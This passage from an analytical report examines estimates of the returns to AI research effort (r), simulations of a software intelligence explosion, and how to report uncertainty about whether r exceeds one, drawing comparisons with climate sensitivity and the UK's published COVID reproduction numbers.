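In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. It therefore drops below one after a fraction 1 − 1/r of the doublings to the limit, where r is the starting value. That fraction is 17 per cent for a starting r of 1.2, 50 per cent for 2 and 72 per cent for 3.6. In the median run, almost all of the four years come from the first speed-up, because the pace peaks only 10 to 30 per cent above the level that speed-up sets (own arithmetic). The exact figure depends on how doublings of software translate into orders of magnitude of training efficiency.

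Forethought says this assumption could be wrong in either direction. Returns might stay near their present value until software is within a factor of ten of the limit, in which case the simulation understates the explosion. Or they might collapse early, if large improvements require enormous experiments that a fixed stock of chips can't run.

Drawing r and the distance to the limits independently is also questionable, because the estimate of r depends on that distance. The last adjustment assumes that software has ten orders of magnitude left before it reaches its limits, and that it uses up three of them by 2030. With six left, the same rule lowers r from 1.7 to 0.85, and with 16 left, it lowers r to about 1.4 (own arithmetic). r should therefore tend to be lower when the limits are closer. Drawing the two jointly would produce more runs that stall early and more that go very far.

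Davidson and Houlden discuss a different objection, that they draw r and p independently instead of drawing λ and β. They reply that the evidence bears on r directly, so an analyst who learned that λ was high should also conclude that β was high. Their reply seems right for growth-ratio estimates, but for chess, where the data identify both exponents, drawing λ and β together would use more of the information.

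They also ran a version in which AI speeds up research gradually before taking it over. Because this version starts earlier, they raised the median r to 1.7 and moved the limit three years further away. The chance of three years of progress in one barely changed, at 59 per cent, but the chance of ten years in one rose to 32 per cent. They take these results as support for their general conclusion. The results also show that the ten-year figure is much more sensitive to assumptions than the three-year figure. In another version, they made new training runs shorter as progress accelerates, which changed either result by no more than about two percentage points.

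### Just below the threshold

The simulation holds computing power fixed, so a run with r below one must eventually slow down. Companies are more likely to keep buying chips. Suppose computing power grows at rate g, AI systems do all of the research, and research effort is still computing power multiplied by efficiency. Effort then grows at g + g_A, where g_A is the growth rate of efficiency. In steady growth, efficiency grows r times as fast as effort:

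g_A = r · (g + g_A), so g_A = g · r/(1 − r)

If r is 0.5, software settles at the same growth rate as computing power, g. It settles at 4 times that rate if r is 0.8, 9 times if r is 0.9, and 19 times if r is 0.95. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half of g to software's growth rate, while raising it from 0.85 to 0.95 adds more than 13 times g (our calculation).

A symmetric interval for r therefore produces a lopsided interval for speed. If r is 0.75, give or take 0.2, the central forecast is 3 times g, but the range runs from 1.2 to 19 times g. If every value of r in the interval is equally likely, the average speed is 4.5 times g, 50% higher than the central forecast (own arithmetic).

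Climate scientists have the same problem. Feedbacks such as extra water vapour multiply the direct warming from carbon dioxide by 1/(1 − f), where f is the combined strength of the feedbacks. The growth of software and chips together has the same form, g/(1 − r). In *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* (2007), Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker showed that a bell curve for f gives a distribution of warming with a long upper tail, and that learning more about the individual feedbacks does little to shorten that tail.

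The analogy no longer applies if r exceeds one, which is plausible. The formula then gives no answer, and growth has no steady rate.

The multiples describe the eventual growth rate, which may take years to reach. The next table assumes that computing power triples each year, that software is also tripling annually when full automation begins, and that β is 0.5. The speeds are this report's own calculations, given as multiples of g.

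| r | Speed after three years | Long-run speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2.2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 3.2 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 4.0 | 19 |
| 1.0 | 5.2 | rises without limit |
| 1.05 | 7.2 | singularity after 5.4 years |

As with fixed computing power, projected progress over the first three years doesn't change abruptly at r = 1, but a forecaster still needs to know whether r is nearer 0.5 or 1. Most of the stretching comes later, when software might be close to its limits.

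Experiments matter even more for the speed of progress than for the threshold. Ho and Whitfill's uncorrected estimate of 0.96 gives a long-run speed of 24 times g. Correcting it with the weight and elasticity they assume for experimental compute lowers that speed to 1.4 times g (own arithmetic). An analyst should settle this correction before trying to estimate r to two decimal places.

### Sampling the whole distribution

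A growth model that uses only the central estimate of r gives a single path, which can be unrepresentative when r is close to one. For chess, the central estimate of 0.825 implies a long-run speed of 4.7 times g. But with a standard error of 0.15 and normally distributed errors, there is a one-in-five chance that the speed is below 2.3 times g and a 31 per cent chance that it exceeds 9 times g or never settles. Cutting the standard error by a third would take more than twice as much data and, if the estimate stayed the same, would only reduce the 31 per cent to 23 per cent (own arithmetic).

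A forecaster should draw r many times from its full distribution, run the model for each draw, and count how often progress passes a chosen level by a given date. The forecaster should draw jointly any inputs that rest on the same evidence. The draws need to include values of r above one, so the model needs a ceiling on software to keep those runs from ending in a singularity. Averaging long-run speeds across the draws doesn't work, because some draws have no long-run speed. The median and the share of runs that pass each level are safer summaries.

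The distribution assumed for r deserves as much scrutiny as the model, because running a few hundred thousand simulations can't show which median is right. If the median r in the Forethought simulation were 0.8 instead of 1.2, with the same threefold spread on either side, r would start above one in about 40 per cent of draws instead of 58 per cent (own arithmetic).

### How GATE treats the parameter

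Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the world economy, includes the Jones law for both software and hardware. For software, *GATE* uses a return of about 1.25, a rough summary of what Erdil and colleagues found across several fields. It takes λ = 0.4 from the chess study and divides by 1.25 to get a β of 0.32. The chess data gave a β of 0.476, so the default combines the chess λ with a higher return than the chess data imply.

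GATE's input is research spending, not researchers, and Epoch AI assumes that 1 per cent more spending adds only about 0.35 per cent to research labour. This lowers λ to 0.14, and the return that GATE actually uses, r with respect to spending, from 1.25 to about 0.44 (own arithmetic). Comparisons with other models therefore depend on which of the two values of r is used. Users can also change both exponents, and the suggested ranges allow values of r from 0.06 to 10 (own arithmetic).

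GATE also handles limits differently. It multiplies the growth rate by the share of the logarithmic distance to the ceiling that remains, so when software is halfway to the ceiling, it grows half as fast as it otherwise would. Growth tapers off from the start even if r is far above one.

The ceilings are also much lower. Epoch AI's GATE model caps software improvement at somewhere between 50 times and 100 million times its level at the start of 2025 (1.7 to 8 orders of magnitude). Forethought assumes a cap of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, measured from the point when AI takes over the research. Under any ceiling in GATE's range, software alone could not produce ten years of progress at tenfold a year, so the 18 per cent would become zero. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom Forethought cites as sceptics, doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude. If they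 are right, three years of progress in one year would also be impossible. Both Epoch AI's and Forethought's ranges are very rough. One of Epoch AI's arguments extrapolates from a single image-recognition system, and another assumes that the progress made since 2014 could happen once more.

GATE can produce fast growth even with a return of 0.44, because software research is only one of its feedback loops. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, explosive growth in standard models comes mainly from an economy's ability to add AI workers much faster than human ones. Epoch AI was surprised by how quickly explosive growth happened in GATE, and by how few tasks AI had to automate first.

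### Loops through chips and the wider economy

Besides improving software, AI systems can design more efficient chips, and the income from AI can pay for more chips. Both let a company run more AI researchers. If these feedback loops are strong, progress may accelerate even if r for software is below one.

A stripped-down case shows how the returns combine. Suppose spending on chips is constant, and a larger AI workforce can come from better software or from chips that do more computation per dollar. Let AI do a share a_S of software research and a share a_H of hardware research, with a fixed number of people doing the rest. If each share also measures how strongly research effort responds to more AI labour, growth accelerates when

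a_S · r_S + a_H · r_H > 1

where r_S and r_H are the returns in the two fields (own derivation). With full automation of both, a return of 0.6 in software and 0.5 in hardware would be enough, although neither field could sustain an acceleration by itself.

Hardware returns appear to be high. GATE uses an estimate of 5.2, based on graphics chips from 2006 to 2022. At that value, automating 5 per cent of hardware research adds 0.26 to the left side, so software needs a return of 0.74 to reach the threshold (own arithmetic).

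Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a general condition for explosive growth when any number of research fields improve one another. They also include an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of the technological and economic loops exceeds the drag from ideas getting harder to find. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result, provided that the automation of tasks advances fast enough. That is a major proviso, since nobody knows how quickly AI will take over work in chip factories or laboratories.

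Forethought's earlier, non-mathematical piece, *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, gives rough probabilities that each loop could sustain acceleration on its own, at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These figures are judgements, but they imply that an analyst who looks only at software will underestimate the chance of acceleration.

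The additional loops are slower. As Epoch AI points out, a software improvement benefits every existing chip at once, while a better chip design benefits only chips made afterwards. A new chip factory also takes about two years to build and bring into production. A forecast for the first year after full automation therefore depends mainly on the first speed-up and on r for software. Over a decade, progress could accelerate even if r for software is well below one, as long as chip research and investment make up the difference.

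## Reporting the uncertainty to readers and decision makers

Most people who read about an estimate of r will remember a single sentence about it. That sentence needs to make clear that r may be above or below one, often to readers who only want to know which.

### What to include

A report of r needs six things:

1. The quantity and the field. State that r means λ/β and not the growth exponent, which measurements stand for efficiency and effort, and which years they cover.
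2. The estimate and its interval, in the same sentence, with the confidence level. Say if the interval comes from a posterior distribution.
3. The probability that r exceeds one, the prior behind it, and the answer that another reasonable prior would give.
4. What the interval leaves out, such as a poor measure of effort or the difference between the field studied and AI research.
5. What would happen at a low, a middle and a high value of r, in units that readers care about.
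6. What new evidence would change the estimate, and in which direction.

Analysts will be most tempted to skip the fifth item, because it means running a model, but without it outcomes seem to change abruptly when r crosses one. An r of 0.98 and an r of 1.02 lead to almost the same outcomes over the next decade, while 0.5 and 0.95, both below one, can lead to very different ones.

### The chess estimate, reported badly and well

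This is an invented example of a poor report:

> Research shows that the returns to software research are below one (r = 0.83), so automated AI research would fizzle out.

The estimate comes from a single chess engine, its interval extends above one, and chess may be a poor guide to AI. An r below one means only that growth slows if the stock of chips is fixed, whereas "fizzle out" suggests that progress stops.

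The chess data exclude some forecasts, even though the estimate is not significantly different from one. Reporting that the data are uninformative sounds more careful, but it is also wrong.

A better report takes longer:

For the Stockfish chess engine since 2013, we estimate the returns to research effort (r = λ/β) at 0.83, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.53 to 1.12. We measure effort by completed tests of proposed changes. If every value of r was equally likely beforehand, there is about a 12 per cent chance that r exceeds one. Two other priors give 9 and 23 per cent. We calculated the interval assuming that returns stayed constant and that more testing causes more progress, and it doesn't account for differences between chess engines and AI research. If testing increased in proportion to efficiency, then after a thousandfold improvement efficiency would be growing at about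 a fifth of its initial rate if r is 0.53, a little over half if r is 0.83, and one and a half times if r is 1.12. Evidence that developers run more tests when they already have promising ideas would lower the estimate.

We calculated the growth rates ourselves from the fitted β of 0.476. They show that "slowing down" is compatible with a thousandfold improvement. Giving three probabilities shows that nobody should quote the 12 per cent as a measurement. Naming the tests lets readers who know Stockfish object that the tests leave out the people who think of the changes.

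Epoch AI reported the same result with most of these qualifications. The labels "foom" and "fizzle" are the weak point, because they obscure the wide band of r values around one where the two outcomes look alike for years. Epoch AI reasonably treats an r of exactly one as a knife-edge case and sets it aside in a footnote.

The word "fizzle" is especially misleading for a company that keeps buying chips. Epoch AI writes that with returns below one, progress would gradually slow "even with continued investment in AI-driven R&D". That is true if the stock of computing power is fixed. But if computing power keeps growing at a steady rate and AI systems do all the research, then at an r of 0.83 software eventually grows almost five times as fast as computing power (own arithmetic).

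### What the UK learned from publishing R

Epidemiologists have a lot of practice reporting estimates that may lie on either side of one. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects, and an epidemic grows if R is above one and shrinks if it is below. From May 2020 to the end of 2022, the UK government regularly published R as a range. Of the 52 ranges listed for the first year, 24 include one (own count), so about every other week officials had to explain a range that left open whether the epidemic was growing or shrinking.

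The UK government's page *The R value and growth rate* (2021) explains well that a range for R that spans one doesn't necessarily mean the epidemic is growing, only that growth "cannot be ruled out". It also expresses the range in numbers of people. If R is between 0.9 and 1.1, every 10 people infected will on average infect between 9 and 11 others.

In June 2020 the government began to publish the daily growth rate of infections beside R. R shows whether infections are rising or falling but not how fast, because two diseases with an R of 2 can spread at very different speeds if one takes days to pass from person to person and the other takes years. The growth rate measures that speed, and estimating it takes fewer assumptions. On 30 April 2021 the range for R was 0.8 to 1.1, which left growth possible, but the range for the growth rate was −4 to −1 per cent a day. The government warned that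 the two ranges might not match exactly, because of rounding and because modelling groups submitted them separately, but a reader who saw both still knew more than one who saw only R. Analysts can do the same for r by publishing λ − β and the current growth rate of efficiency beside it.

The ranges came from about a dozen university and government groups with different models and data. *Reproduction number (R) and growth rate* (2021) explains that officials combined them with a method that counts disagreement between models as part of the uncertainty, then rounded the lower end down and the upper end up. They gave every model equal weight, whereas the standard method would have given less weight to models with more uncertain estimates and so favored overconfident ones. The same risk applies to r, where a narrow interval may only mean that the analyst left something out.

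Officials also scored each estimate from 0 to 3 for reliability, based on the number of hospital admissions and how unevenly cases were spread across the area. Estimates that scored 0 or 1 carried a fixed warning that they were not "robust enough to inform policy decisions alone". SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on COVID-19* (July 2020), from the modelling group that advised the government, had given a similar warning about low case numbers. A fixed warning would also suit estimates of r. It would apply to the Bayesian estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers and linear programming, which each rest on one average growth rate, but not to the chess estimate.

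An average r for "software" could hide a small, fast-improving kind of AI research, just as an average R can hide a fast-growing variant of a virus. By spring 2021 the government had stopped publishing an R for the whole UK, because the average described no actual place well. In a pandemic document that the UK's Covid-19 inquiry has since published, SPI-M-O (2025) warned that when an old variant is declining, the overall R will not show a new one growing fast from a low base. Suppose 99 per cent of infections come from a variant that shrinks by 2 per cent a day and 1 per cent from a variant that grows by 8 per cent a day. Total infections are falling, yet the new variant will overtake the old one in about 47 days (own arithmetic with invented figures).

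The comparison with R has limits because infections fall when R is below one, whereas AI still improves when r is below one. Someone who remembers R from the pandemic may therefore find a low r more reassuring than it is. Estimates of R also described transmission only two to three weeks earlier in the same epidemic, but analysts apply estimates of r from years when people did most of the research to a time when people will do little or none of it.

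### Numbers, words and trust

Analysts sometimes leave out an interval because they fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce readers' trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. They varied whether a reported fact came with no uncertainty, a numerical range or a verbal statement that the figure was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

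Readers can also misinterpret words that express probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90 per cent and "unlikely" for those below 33 per cent. For *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), David Budescu and colleagues showed people in 24 countries sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities they thought the sentences were meant to convey. The answers were closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. They were closer to the intended probabilities when the numerical range appeared next to the word.

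A report on computer vision that says only that r is "likely" above one will probably lead some readers to assume a probability of about 50 per cent, although the original estimate implies about 88 per cent. The UK epidemic modellers often gave both numbers and words. In October 2020 SPI-M-O reported an R between 1.3 and 1.5 and added that it was "almost certainly above 1" in every region of England.

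Neither study settles how to report r. Both used statements from established statistical or scientific bodies, and trust might fall further when the subject is speculative and the interval covers opposite outcomes. Readers can also misunderstand a number they trust.

### When a simulation looks like evidence

Readers can also trust a number too much. After Davidson and Houlden published their simulation of a software intelligence explosion, one reader objected online that it contained far more formal modeling than its inputs could support. The paper was about 40 pages long and used thousands of random draws, but several inputs came from asking a handful of people to guess. The critic acknowledged the paper's many caveats, but expected casual readers to see the mathematics and overestimate the strength of the evidence.

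The sharpest part of the objection was about how far software can improve before reaching its limits. The paper suggested that better data could make learning at least 3 times and plausibly 300 times as efficient. The critic asked why the figure couldn't be 3 million, and found no argument that ruled it out.

Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code and that the length came from estimating its inputs from several angles. Writing the model down also lets other people see the reasoning and put in their own numbers. He said the paper rounds its main results to one significant figure and warns readers not to treat them as exact. But he conceded that the uncertainty about the limits is much wider than the range in the simulation. He also removed the word "exactly" from a description of what the paper forecasts and promised to add more qualifications, although reviewers had told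 him that an earlier draft had too many.

I think Davidson is right to keep the simulation, since a forecaster who drops it still relies on the same guesses and makes them harder to find. A different, back-of-the-envelope estimate was posted with all its inputs, so a reader was able to find a mistake in how it combined labour and computing power. The original result had favoured acceleration. The corrected return, after allowing for fixed computing power, was 0.90 if software improves 3.5-fold a year and 0.99 if it improves fourfold.

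An analyst can address the critic's worry by labelling every input as measured, adjusted by judgement or guessed, and putting those labels next to the headline result. This would be a better answer than extra caveats. For Davidson and Houlden's r, the label would show that the value of 1.2 comes from one measured value, 1.4, and five adjustments made by judgement. If an author believes an input's true range is much wider than the simulated one, the simulation should use the wider range.

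### How the September 2026 paper and its coverage described r

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reached a far larger audience than any earlier work on r. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist. In the main text, they report that Ho and Whitfill found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI research. They call the uncertainty "substantial" but give the 90 per cent intervals in an endnote. Two of the three intervals include r = 1.

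According to the main text, if r stayed at these levels and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 1.5 years of full automation, and a year of today's progress would take about five weeks. The calculation, in the supplement, uses the averages of the central estimates, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these values, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, so the pace rises tenfold after about eight and a half doublings.

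That is one path from the middle of a wide distribution. The table holds β and the first doubling time fixed and varies only r (own arithmetic).

| r | Where the value comes from | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | Low end of the computer vision interval | Never, because growth slows |
| 1.1 | Just above the threshold | 5 years |
| 1.2 | Lowest central estimate | 2.6 years |
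| 1.39 | Ratio of the averages used in the paper | 1.4 years |
| 1.9 | Highest central estimate | 9 months |

Even the central estimates alone give anything from nine months to more than two and a half years. The paper would have been clearer with two or three of these rows in the main text. Its supplement discusses the uncertainty well, including the errors that may have made past estimates of r too high or too low.

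News reports differed in how much of the paper's uncertainty they kept. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* for Axios, wrote that the researchers consider an explosion "far from certain", but also that models able to automate their own improvement "will create" one. The paper says "could". Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, kept both the "could" and the word "tentative" for the extrapolation in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028.

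The Brazilian magazine Exame gave a different impression in *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026), which reported that the explosion hasn't begun but that the newest systems are probably nearing the turning point. It also gave the tenfold figure, with the condition that nothing holds the process back. In China, 董's *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* put the five weeks in the headline.

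Olson's "far from certain" and Exame's "nearing the turning point" both have a basis in the paper, though they seem to contradict each other. Olson's phrase is about whether an explosion will happen at all, and the paper lists several things that could prevent one. Exame's is about how much AI helps researchers now. The paper says the productivity gains haven't reached the level needed for an explosion and that newer systems are "likely approaching that threshold".

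Cunningham and colleagues set this threshold for the whole feedback loop during the period when people still do part of the research, and it is easy to confuse with an r of one. Their calibration is too loose to show how close the loop is to the threshold, so "approaching" should have come with a number or a warning that no good estimate exists.

### Deciding before the answer is known

A government can't wait for the interval to exclude one. In September 2020, SPI-M-O (2020) put the UK's reproduction number, R, between 1.0 and 1.2, but already judged it "highly likely" that infections were moving from local outbreaks to growth across the country, because R was above one in most of England's local authority districts. Waiting for the published range to exclude one would have taken only another week, when it rose to 1.1 to 1.4. Evidence about r, the returns to research effort, arrives far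 more slowly. If the true value for Stockfish is 0.83, it would take almost two more decades of data to have just a 50% chance of excluding one.

The useful comparison is between the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability of a dangerous acceleration, C the cost of a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary, and B the net benefit of having taken it if the acceleration comes. The precaution is worth taking on average if

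p · B > (1 − p) · C

which means that B/C must exceed (1 − p)/p. At a probability of 12 per cent, the benefit has to be at least 7.3 times the cost. At 30 per cent it has to be 2.3 times the cost, and at 50 per cent the two need only be equal (own arithmetic). Statistical significance doesn't appear in the formula.

The dispute about r hardly matters for some precautions. If requiring AI companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI researchers would be worth 20 times its cost in an acceleration, the requirement is justified at any probability of acceleration above 5 per cent. The 22 researchers recommend this kind of reporting, which would also provide the data that analysts need to estimate r. But a long compulsory pause would cost much more, so B/C might be close to one, and a government's choice could then depend on whether p is 30 or 60 per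 cent.

Both kinds of mistake do harm. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes the danger of losing control of AI systems, but also says that faster progress could bring medical cures years sooner. It tells policymakers to weigh the harm from delay and the potential for abuse, such as a government slowing every company except its favourite.

An adviser should first describe the outcome that the government wants to avoid, such as three years of AI progress in one year, and then estimate the probability of that outcome, which is the p in the formula, from the whole distribution of r. The probability that r exceeds one should not be used as p, because a large first speed-up could be dangerous even if r is below one.

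Governments can also prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence appears. The 22 researchers argue for this approach because an explosion would outpace normal policymaking. The trigger should be something that changes quickly and an auditor can check, such as the share of research done by AI systems or the rate at which algorithms become more efficient. A new estimate of r would be a poor trigger because the acceleration may be well under way by the time the estimate's interval lies wholly above one.
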